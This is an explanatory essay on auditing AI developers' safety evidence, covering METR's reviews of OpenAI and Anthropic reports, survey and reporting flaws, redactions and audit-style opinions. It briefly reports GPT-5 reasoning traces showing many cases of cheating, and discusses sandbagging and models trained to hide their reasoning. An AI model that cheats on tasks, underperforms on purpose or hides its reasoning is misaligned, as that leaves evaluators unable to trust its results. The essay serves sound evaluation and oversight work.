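In its report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI asked whether the model matched a capable mid-career research engineer and concluded, based on four of its own tests, that it could "rule this out". In one test, GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5 percent at fixing real bugs from OpenAI's research. In another, with 20 problems that had each taken an OpenAI team more than a day, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the models compared, at 5.8 percent. The conclusion may well be right, but before relying on it, an assessor should ask what scores would have led OpenAI to the opposite conclusion,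 and whether chance or weak elicitation explains why GPT-5.5 did not beat the older model.

No test can close this gap completely, so it makes sense to allow for error. According to Apollo Research (2026), the EU Code of Practice requires developers to include safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. A developer could, for example, add safeguards when its model comes within a certain distance of a dangerous threshold.

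### What published reports leave out

A reader can make these checks only if the developer describes its test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, developers should report the number of questions, an example question, the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and a comparison with human performance. They should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability and what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion.

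Some of these details could help an attacker, so the developer can show those only to an independent body, which confirms in the published report that it has seen them. STREAM measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could score well by fully describing a bad test.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted how many of the applicable criteria each test met at least partly:

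| Report | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 for one test, 8 of 22 for another |
| Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

Between them, the reports met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, so each company could improve by copying the others. No report included an example question, a full account of how testers elicited the model's abilities, or specific conditions that would have overturned the conclusion. An outsider needs the elicitation account and those conditions to judge a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

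A missing comparison can also change how a reader understands a score. Google compared Gemini's results only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons gives Gemini an unfair advantage, because the experts took a harder version of the test.

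All three researchers helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could grade the reports differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They also chose reports that were more detailed than most, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse at the time.

The evidence for 2026 is less systematic. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 includes the token limits for AISI's hacking tests and notes that scores were still rising at those limits, the kind of detail STREAM calls for. But NPR found in September that the details behind results in such reports "can be scant", and Conrad Stosz of Transluce called transparency in the field "quite poor overall". Outside evaluators have begun to disclose their own testing conditions under a voluntary standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, for example, disclosed that it had agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra, received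 four, and reduced the scope of its work. Its failure to find something is therefore weaker evidence that it isn't there.

### A checklist for one claim

Suppose the developer of the hacking model claims that it "cannot break into a company network without human help". The evidence is ten attempts at each of the forty tasks, with a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt. The findings below are invented.

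| Question | What the assessor finds | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Which kind of claim is it? | A claim about the most the model can do | The test needs strong elicitation |
| Do the tasks match the claim? | Only five involve moving from one computer to another | The other 35 are weak evidence about networks |
| Was the budget large enough? | 120 of 400 runs stopped at the limit | The score is a lower bound |
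| Did the model refuse? | The safety filter ended 60 runs | Repeat the test without the filter |
| Were the successes real? | Transcripts show no shortcuts | The two successes stand |
| Did the model suspect a test? | A few traces mention one, but none discusses failing on purpose | No sign of sandbagging, though it remains possible |
| Had the model seen the tasks? | The developer wrote them and never published them | Contamination is unlikely |
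| Could anyone solve the tasks? | Reference solutions work for 36 of the 40 | Repair or drop the other four |
| What result would have disproved the claim? | The developer never decided | Agree on a threshold before the next run |

The assessor should not accept the claim yet. The developer could rerun the 34 workable tasks that the model has not solved, without the filter and with 50 million tokens per attempt, for about $3,400 at AISI's average cost. The developer should also add more tasks that involve a whole network, because a larger token budget cannot make the existing ones more relevant.

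## Four reviews of developers' own evidence

A set of forty hacking tasks is easier to audit than much of the evidence that developers supply. In four reviews from 2025 and 2026, outsiders judged a questionnaire, an experiment too expensive to repeat, a staff survey and an estimate of how fast research was moving. Two of the reviews covered evidence from OpenAI, and two covered evidence from Anthropic.

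The accountants' tests for a company's own information still apply. An assessor asks who produced the evidence, whether anything is missing, whether it is precise enough for the conclusion, and whether evidence from another source agrees with it.

### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR assessed how much risk of catastrophic loss of control the model, or others likely to follow soon, posed. METR's measurements would be reassuring only if the model had not deliberately underperformed, which METR could partly investigate itself. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating.

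Some relevant facts are known only to the developer. For example, if a developer had penalised its model during training for writing down suspicious thoughts, clean reasoning traces would prove very little, and an outsider could not tell this from reading them. METR asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist", and says the answers made it more confident that its results were not misleading.

METR used OpenAI's answers alongside its own tests, as an accountant uses management's representations in a financial audit. A manager's plans may be unwritten, but training a model leaves configuration files and logs, so an assessor who asks about training should also ask for the records behind the most important answers.

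OpenAI says it also gave outside testers of GPT-5 "select evaluation results" to show the improvements in ability it was seeing. Such results can help an assessor decide where to look, but an assessor can't treat a set the developer selected as complete.

In a forum comment, Lucas Sato of METR says the public version of METR's findings left out further details and specific wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. He says none of this affected the conclusions, which may be true, but small differences in wording can matter a great deal in a representation. For example, "We did not train the model to hide its reasoning" is a much stronger statement than "we are not aware of having done so".

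It also matters which model the answers covered. "GPT-5" was a family of models behind a router, and Sato says METR tested gpt-5-thinking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), customers could also get gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that uses extra computing power in parallel. OpenAI did not repeat its safety evaluations in that setting because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies". This is plausible for a test of whether the model refuses harmful requests, but less convincing for a claim about the most a model can do, because extra computing power often raises scores.

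When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied updated answers to key claims from a questionnaire that METR had written for its Frontier Risk Report. Updating the answers is good practice, because a statement that is true of one model may be false of the next. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its harness.

### The gpt-oss experiment that outsiders did not repeat

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, so anyone could download the model and train it further. A developer can't rely on filters or account checks to control a model that runs on other people's computers, and it can't recall the weights if it later discovers a danger. OpenAI therefore had to consider what gpt-oss could do both as released and after a hostile user had retrained it.

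OpenAI tested whether a malicious actor could bring gpt-oss up to "High" capability in areas such as biology or hacking. High is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. In biology, it means the model can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI used adversarial fine-tuning, in which the developer plays the attacker and trains its own model to be as dangerous as possible.

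If OpenAI's engineers had chosen poor data or stopped training too early, the retrained model would have looked safer than one a determined attacker could produce.

OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiment. Over several weeks, it shared records of the model's attempts and details of the fine-tuning, and collected recommendations, some of which led it to change the final fine-tuning process. OpenAI says its paper and system card list the recommendations it adopted and give its reasons for rejecting the others. Other developers should publish the same information, because it lets readers see where the reviewers asked for more than the developer did.

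OpenAI chose a review over an independent attempt for two reasons. The experiment needed infrastructure and expertise that are uncommon outside the major AI companies, so an attempt with less of both would probably not have revealed the worst case. OpenAI also thought the assessors' time was better spent confirming its claims. This reasoning has considerable merit, because a small team's failure to make gpt-oss dangerous would have been weak evidence, and OpenAI could have cited it as if it were strong.

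The choice still left several things unchecked. Reviewers who read about an experiment can't tell whether a second run would produce the same scores. They can suggest better training data, but only an actual run would show how much more dangerous that data makes the model. OpenAI's account also doesn't mention any check that the reviewers had received the records of every run. An omitted run in which the model did unusually well would have mattered more than all the others.

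Because the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can now repeat the experiment, and a single success at High level would refute the claim. But that result would come too late to undo the harm of the release.

### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The concern is that a model able to do researchers' jobs could speed up dangerous work, including the development of more powerful AI.

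METR's review reconstructed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research in key fields. Anthropic concentrated on AI research, the field it understands best, as an early proxy for the others. The model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer show that it lacked the ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members.

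The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and harness. Eleven people chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five chose another. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

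Anthropic summarised the result: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five had not directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

| | Below 50 percent | Higher answer | No direct answer |
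|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic's summary implied | 16 | 0 | 0 |

One missing answer out of sixteen is a small error, and Anthropic may have been right about what the person meant. But anyone who relied on the summary would have believed the staff were unanimous.

The answer options are a bigger problem. If all sixteen people had thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, they would have ticked the same box as sixteen people who put the chance at 1 percent. Anthropic needed to show that the risk was very low, and no set of answers to this question could have shown that. METR called this a significant issue and recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage.

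METR also had a minor concern about the follow-up, because people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The follow-up would have been biased even without any pressure. Suppose three people misread the question, and two answered too high and one too low. If the company questions only those with high answers, it corrects two mistakes and leaves the third. An auditor would introduce a similar bias by rechecking only the errors that made the client look bad. Anthropic could have avoided this bias by asking all sixteen the same follow-up question.

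Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and stated at the top that it was a main input into ruling ASL-4 in or out. (ASL-4 is one of Anthropic's AI safety levels, which set the safeguards a model needs.) Anthropic also labelled the table containing the key question as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought it reasonable to tell respondents the survey's purpose but suspected that this framing nudged them towards low estimates.

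METR wanted a larger sample too. That would help less than one might expect if colleagues share the same blind spots. If the errors in their estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the average of sixteen answers is about as reliable as the average of two independent ones:

*16 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9*

With 160 people, the figure rises only to 2.0. METR also doubted the answers regardless of how many there were, because running randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work. It especially doubted people's estimates of the most a model could do when they had not used it for long.

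Two steps in the argument needed support that the survey could not give. One was Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, ideally backed by comparisons between fields. METR lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to investigate the point deeply.

Anthropic also treated full automation as the danger point. METR pointed out that progress could speed up enormously before then, for example if models wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. METR marked itself "uncertain" on whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

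METR had more information than the public did. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the risk report and some results from monitoring for signs of faster research. In correspondence, Anthropic added examples of mistakes that Opus 4.6 makes and an analysis of how staff used the model. METR also drew on an earlier review, in which Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR found the published summaries generally consistent with this material, and thought the additional information was meaningful evidence of a lower risk.

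Even so, METR found that the evidence in the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion because it had run its own evaluations of the model, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR says, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have rated some of the problems as critical.

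This outside evidence is good, but it comes from months of public use after release, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a model. A company that had released a more dangerous model based on the same survey would also have discovered the danger through public use. The evidence doesn't apply to stronger models either, and METR states that neither the risk report nor its review applies to Claude Mythos Preview.

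METR began the official review on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and delivered two versions of its review on April 27. The original version covers the risk report as Anthropic first published it. The updated version takes account of corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, including the missing survey answer. It also omits a minor complaint that Anthropic slightly overstated the survey's result by leaving out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the harness.

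METR advises people to read the original version, which is right for anyone judging how careful the developer was. The updated version reports no problems with how the evidence was presented, but only on the assumption that Anthropic would fix them. If an assessor publishes only the review written after the developer's corrections, readers can't see how many corrections were needed.

### The August report and the factor of two

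By summer, partial automation of AI research had become a pressing question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the threshold is reached when AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

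Anthropic said in the August report that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software and that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic also gave METR a private version of the risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic said that research was faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's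 leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The public wording could be literally true and still give the wrong impression. Suppose the 1.97 estimate has a standard error of 0.3. The chance that the true figure is above two would then be about 46 percent. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would reduce that chance, but not enough for a reader to assume the figure is comfortably below two. An auditor would want a more precise estimate when the number is this close to a threshold.

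METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees with Anthropic that the models covered (those that existed on July 15) posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

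METR had far better evidence than in the spring. Its review was part of a larger investigation that also assessed how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Anthropic supplied data for about 11 weeks. thezvi quotes METR's list of evidence in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews and, in a few cases, withheld information as too sensitive.

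METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence very thoroughly but did not repeat the company's tests. It did not try the unreleased models itself and, according to Brinsa, did not ask to. It could check Anthropic's calculations and compare the scores with other internal records, but it had to trust that the scores were right.

METR also had the advantage of hindsight over the August report, because it saw data up to late October. Acceleration that was hard to recognise in July may have looked obvious three months later. But hindsight can't explain the whole disagreement, because Anthropic admitted in its own private version that the speed-up might exceed two.

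Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would analyse its own progress, including where it stood against its safety policy.

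McCandlish does not answer the criticism that the August report understated the acceleration. His argument for secrecy does not rebut it, because Anthropic could have written "about two, and possibly more" without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

Anthropic does deserve credit for sharing the private version, because METR could not have compared the two without it. In October, METR reviewed another part of the same risk report, on misaligned models in high-stakes settings, with much less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they based their fairly lightweight review solely on the internal risk report. Reviewers who see only a report can find weak reasoning in it, but they can't check its figures against the underlying data.

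Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for its reviews, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. In this case METR criticised Anthropic on an important point shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public. That counts against the idea that dependence kept METR from criticising the company, although outsiders can't know what it might have written with more freedom.

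### Grading the evidence

The table grades the developers' evidence using the accountants' tests. The grades are judgements, and no standard defines the boundary between "fair" and "weak".

| Evidence | Source | Completeness | Precision | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 checklist | Weak: OpenAI's own answers | Unknown: the full checklist is private | Unknown, because the exact wording is private | Fair for METR's test results, unknown for the answers |
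| gpt-oss fine-tuning | Fair: OpenAI's experiment, with records of the model's attempts | Unknown: no described check for missing runs | Good enough to judge the method | Weak: outside opinions on the method, no outside results |
| February survey | Weak: employees' opinions, some revised after follow-up | Weak: a missing answer counted as a "no" | Very weak: the lowest answer covered everything below 50 percent | Good for the conclusion, none for the survey |
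| August speed estimate | Fair: internal data and interviews, but no repeated tests | Fair for METR, weak for the public | Weak in public, better in private | Mixed: METR agreed that the risk was low, but not that the threshold was clearly uncrossed |

The February survey has the worst evidence in the table, yet METR accepted the conclusion drawn from it. Someone who only wants to know whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous can therefore be fairly relaxed. A regulator deciding how far to trust the company's next survey should give more weight to the faults, because the outside evidence about Opus 4.6 will not cover a new model.

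All four developers' submissions also came from people with an interest in the release. That doesn't make them wrong, but they need better precision or completeness to make up for their source. The August data did this best, because METR could compare several kinds of internal record. A benchmark score, a spending record and an interview can each be misleading, but they are unlikely to all be misleading in the same way by accident.

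### What in-house teams know

In-house teams often know much more than the people who review them. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who it believes are the company's best informed on measuring acceleration. They met with METR often, collected data and commented on the analysis. METR says its understanding of what might hold back further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information, so a reviewer who stopped after the first batch of data might have confidently published a wrong conclusion.

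Some tests, such as the gpt-oss experiment, also need equipment that no outside assessor has. A rule that counted only independent tests would have replaced OpenAI's strong attempt with someone else's weaker one, which would be worse evidence for a claim that a model *can't* become dangerous.

But expertise did not prevent the faults in the February survey. An outsider can tell "below 50 percent" from "very low", and fifteen answers from sixteen, without knowing how Claude works. People inside a company may miss such faults because they already have an answer in mind. The reviewers of gpt-oss had fewer resources than OpenAI, but their recommendations still changed the experiment.

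In-house experts can also judge their own tools too generously. The GPT-5 system card describes how OpenAI used a language model to check whether statements were true. People who checked the same statements agreed with the model 75 percent of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements, found that the model tended to catch more errors than the people did, and became more confident in it. OpenAI may be right, but it was judging its own grader, so an assessor should ask to read a sample of the disagreements without being told which verdicts came from the model.

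Knowing a system well doesn't make someone good at measuring its effects. Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast. The figures measure different things, since a researcher who writes code in an hour may still wait a week for a training run. Using the poll to measure the company's progress would have overstated the speedup about sixfold.

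Developers don't have all the relevant expertise either. For GPT-5, OpenAI invited outside specialists to work through their own biological scenarios from start to finish on a helpful-only version of the model. The specialists scored how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI's engineers know how to get answers out of the model, but a working biologist can better judge whether those answers would work in a laboratory.

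A developer's expertise is a good reason to let it run a difficult test, but not to let it also choose the records, score the outcome and write the conclusion without a check. Accountants treat a company's own actuary similarly. They use the actuary's work but test what went into it.

When a developer says that nobody else could run a test, the assessor should ask which step outsiders can't do. In an experiment like the one on gpt-oss, the hard step is retraining the model. Testing the retrained model takes far fewer resources, and the assessor could do it on the developer's own computers if the model is too dangerous to hand over. The assessor could also choose one or two of the training recipes before the work starts. The developer would still do the retraining, but the assessor would see the results firsthand.

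## Stating the conclusion and its limits

The assessor has to write a conclusion that readers won't mistake for a stronger one. Financial auditors choose among four forms of opinion, and their rules are useful for AI audits mainly because they distinguish finding a problem from being unable to determine whether there is one.

### The four forms of opinion

Under PCAOB's *AS 3101*, auditors can give an unqualified, or clean, opinion when they have followed the board's standards and concluded that the accounts as a whole are fair in all material respects. *AS 3105* covers three other opinions. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts "except for" a named problem. In an adverse opinion, the auditor states that the accounts are not fair. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion.

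The auditor chooses by asking whether the problem is a known error or missing evidence, and how far its effects could spread. A table from AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, sets out the choice for material problems:

| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer |

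Suppose an AI developer publishes the results of twenty tests, and an assessor has to judge whether the publication is fair. The logs show that the model solved twelve hacking tasks, not the two reported, but the other nineteen results are right. The assessor would qualify the opinion. If the developer had published the best of six runs for every test, the opinion would be adverse. If a server failure had destroyed only the hacking logs, the assessor would again qualify the opinion, because evidence was missing. If the developer refused to show any logs, the assessor would disclaim an opinion.

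Missing evidence therefore never leads to an adverse opinion, however suspicious the gap looks, because an auditor also needs evidence to conclude that the accounts are wrong.

Deciding whether an effect is "pervasive" takes some judgement. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish edition of the international standard, counts effects as pervasive if they reach beyond specific items, could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concern disclosures fundamental to users' understanding. The hacking result is only one of twenty, but a regulator reading the publication to learn about hacking might consider it fundamental.

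Many AI assessments cover a single claim. If the assessor can't get the evidence for that claim, an "except for" conclusion would exclude the only thing being assessed, so the assessor should issue a disclaimer instead. AI assessors should expect to write disclaimers much more often than financial auditors do.

When auditors disclaim an opinion because of a scope limitation, the PCAOB tells them to explain why but not to list the procedures they performed, since the list could overshadow the disclaimer. Readers of an AI assessment usually need that list, so the assessor should put the disclaimer in the first sentence and the list after it.

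### Scope limitations and findings

"The developer did not show us its list of runs" is a scope limitation, while "The list contains four runs that the developer did not publish" is a finding. Assessors often write something in between, such as "We found no evidence of unreported runs", which would be true whether they had searched all the computing records or never asked for them. It is better to describe the search: "We compared the 400 published runs with the gateway's records for October and found no others."

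An assessor can sometimes overcome a limitation by using other evidence. Under PCAOB's *AI 23* (here "AI" means "auditing interpretation"), an auditor who could not watch a stock count because of its timing, but who satisfied themselves about the stock in another way, has no significant limitation and need not mention one. Similarly, an assessor whose client has lost the harness's logs might recover complete transcripts from the gateway. The loss would still be worth mentioning in an AI audit report, because there are no settled rules yet on which substitutes are good enough.

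It also helps to judge the developer's argument separately from the model. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, though METR agreed with that conclusion on other grounds. If an assessor puts both points in one sentence, critics and the developer will each quote only the half that supports their position.

Readers may also assume that an auditor approves of anything its review doesn't address. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* prevents this on one point by stating that Anthropic's report relies substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

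### One claim in three versions

In this invented example, a developer claims that its model M-4 "cannot take over a company network without human help". M-4 failed all 100 of its attempts on a simulated network, each limited to 50 million tokens.

An assessor who has only reviewed the developer's results could write:

> We express no conclusion on whether M-4 can take over a company network. We read the developer's report of October 20, 2026, and its description of the test. The developer reports that M-4, version 4.1, failed all 100 attempts between October 3 and 9. We did not run the model, read the transcripts or check the developer's written statement that there were no unreported runs. Our review applies only to version 4.1, and readers should disregard it if the developer corrects its report.

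With access to the records and a chance to repeat part of the test, the assessor could write:

> In our opinion, the developer has fairly stated that M-4, version 4.1, failed all 100 attempts at its network test between October 3 and 9, 2026. From November 2 to 13, we read all 100 transcripts, matched the runs to the gateway's records and made 30 more attempts in the developer's harness, all of which failed. We relied on the developer's written statements that it gave us the version it had tested and that no run bypassed the gateway, and our opinion is void if either statement proves false. We express no conclusion on what M-4 could do with a better harness or a larger budget.

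After independent testing with deep access, the assessor could write:

> In our opinion, a skilled user who uses up to 200 million tokens on an attempt is unlikely to get M-4, version 4.1, to autonomously take over a network like those we tested. Between October 12 and November 27, 2026, we made 300 attempts on three networks of our own, which had no active defences. All failed, though the best completed 5 of 12 steps, and none progressed after 90 million tokens. We used a version without safeguards and fine-tuned it on the developer's servers to improve its hacking. We also read its reasoning traces and interviewed nine staff. We compared hashes to confirm the version, but relied on the developer's written statement that it had not trained the model to hide this ability. Our opinion lapses on May 31, 2027, or earlier if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools, or if a new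 method substantially raises similar models' scores.

In the second version, the 130 failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3 percent, and that limit applies only to the developer's own harness. Even the third version omits the developer's word "cannot", because 300 failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 1 percent. The developer should therefore change its claim to match the opinion.

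The second opinion is about a past test, so it would still be true if M-4 were retrained, though much less useful. The third is about what people can do with the model now, so it needs an expiry date.

Developers sometimes want a conclusion to cover models beyond those assessed. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. An assessor who endorses such a claim should make sure that outsiders can tell when a new model falls outside the scope. A scope defined as "models of similar ability" would leave that decision to the developer.

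### Evidence the public cannot see

The assessor of M-4 could tell readers what the conclusion was based on. This was harder for METR in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The work ran from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR used much of the same access for its review of the August risk report. It also saw Anthropic's records on training compute and how efficiently the company was using its computing power and data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores covered three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

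METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which can't account for the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers or for the possibility that unusually slow earlier progress at Anthropic makes the recent change look too large. METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considers this estimate very uncertain too.

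Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer, unreleased models. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models can still argue that there was one jump and otherwise no change of pace.

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it kept details confidential because they could help other AI developers go faster. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

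uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, describes a table in which METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says the table and other notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Some redactions, however, are hard even to describe without revealing the secret. METR's analysis of what might slow further progress was among the redacted parts, so readers have to take its finding of no significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months largely on trust. METR itself isn't confident in that finding.

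According to the translation, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. METR's full case may still be stronger than the public one, as thezvi takes METR to be implying. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project estimated a doubling, and another competent team could have read the same files and estimated a factor of 1.5.

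In the accountants' terms, Anthropic imposed only a small scope limitation, because METR received most of what it asked for. METR was much more restricted in what it could show its readers. No form of audit opinion covers that kind of restriction, since financial auditors don't publish their working papers either. Investors accept this partly because the auditor follows a detailed standard and PCAOB inspectors can review the working papers. METR's readers have neither protection, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

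### What a redaction statement should tell readers

METR opens its reports on developers' non-public information with a short statement about redactions. These statements have differed a great deal.

| Report | METR's account of the redactions | Consequence for readers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Sato says none affected the conclusions | They can follow the argument, though some details are missing |
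| Frontier Risk Report, spring 2026 | Nothing important to the conclusions is missing, except where the report notes it | They can follow most of the argument, if METR judged importance well |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | They know that the argument is incomplete and roughly where |

The statement in the Frontier Risk Report is close to a clean opinion, and METR uses the accountants' word "qualified" for a redaction statement with exceptions. But METR explicitly noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's key claims, and METR did not mark these removals. That is a defensible use of materiality, but a reader might have found those details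 more or less persuasive than METR did.

The November statement is much less reassuring and more useful. It warns readers that the public evidence cannot carry the conclusion by itself.

In its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the redactions by their scope, their materiality, Anthropic's reasons for them, and the balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency. Other assessors could use the same criteria and also state the conclusion they would have reached from the public evidence alone, so that readers can compare the two conclusions and see how much they are taking on trust.

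The terms for such statements are improving. According to Reuters, the October agreement that gave METR employee-level access lets Anthropic require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing the withheld information. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier still need approval to publish. A public objection would tell readers that the assessor disagrees with a redaction, but they would have no way to judge who is right.

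### Reports for a few readers

Accountants can also handle sensitive evidence by issuing a restricted-use report, in which they name the people who may rely on the report and warn that nobody else should. SOC 2 reports usually work like this. A cloud provider shows the full report to customers, often under a confidentiality agreement, and may publish a short SOC 3 report for everyone else. The customers with the most at stake can therefore read the description of the tests and the exceptions.

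METR's assessment was meant for the public, but the developer being assessed could see the full report and the public could not. It would be closer to accounting practice to give the full report to a regulator or an independent committee of the developer's board, and to publish a version that names who received the full one. thezvi wants Congress to see the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. A subpoena is slow, and a contract could have required that a regulator receive the report from the start.

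This arrangement also has weaknesses, since more copies mean more chances of a leak and few regulators have staff who could evaluate 100 pages on training efficiency. But a second informed reader would make it harder for a developer to redact embarrassing facts as trade secrets, and would give the assessor a reason to be careful with ambiguous data.

### Whether companies act on the findings

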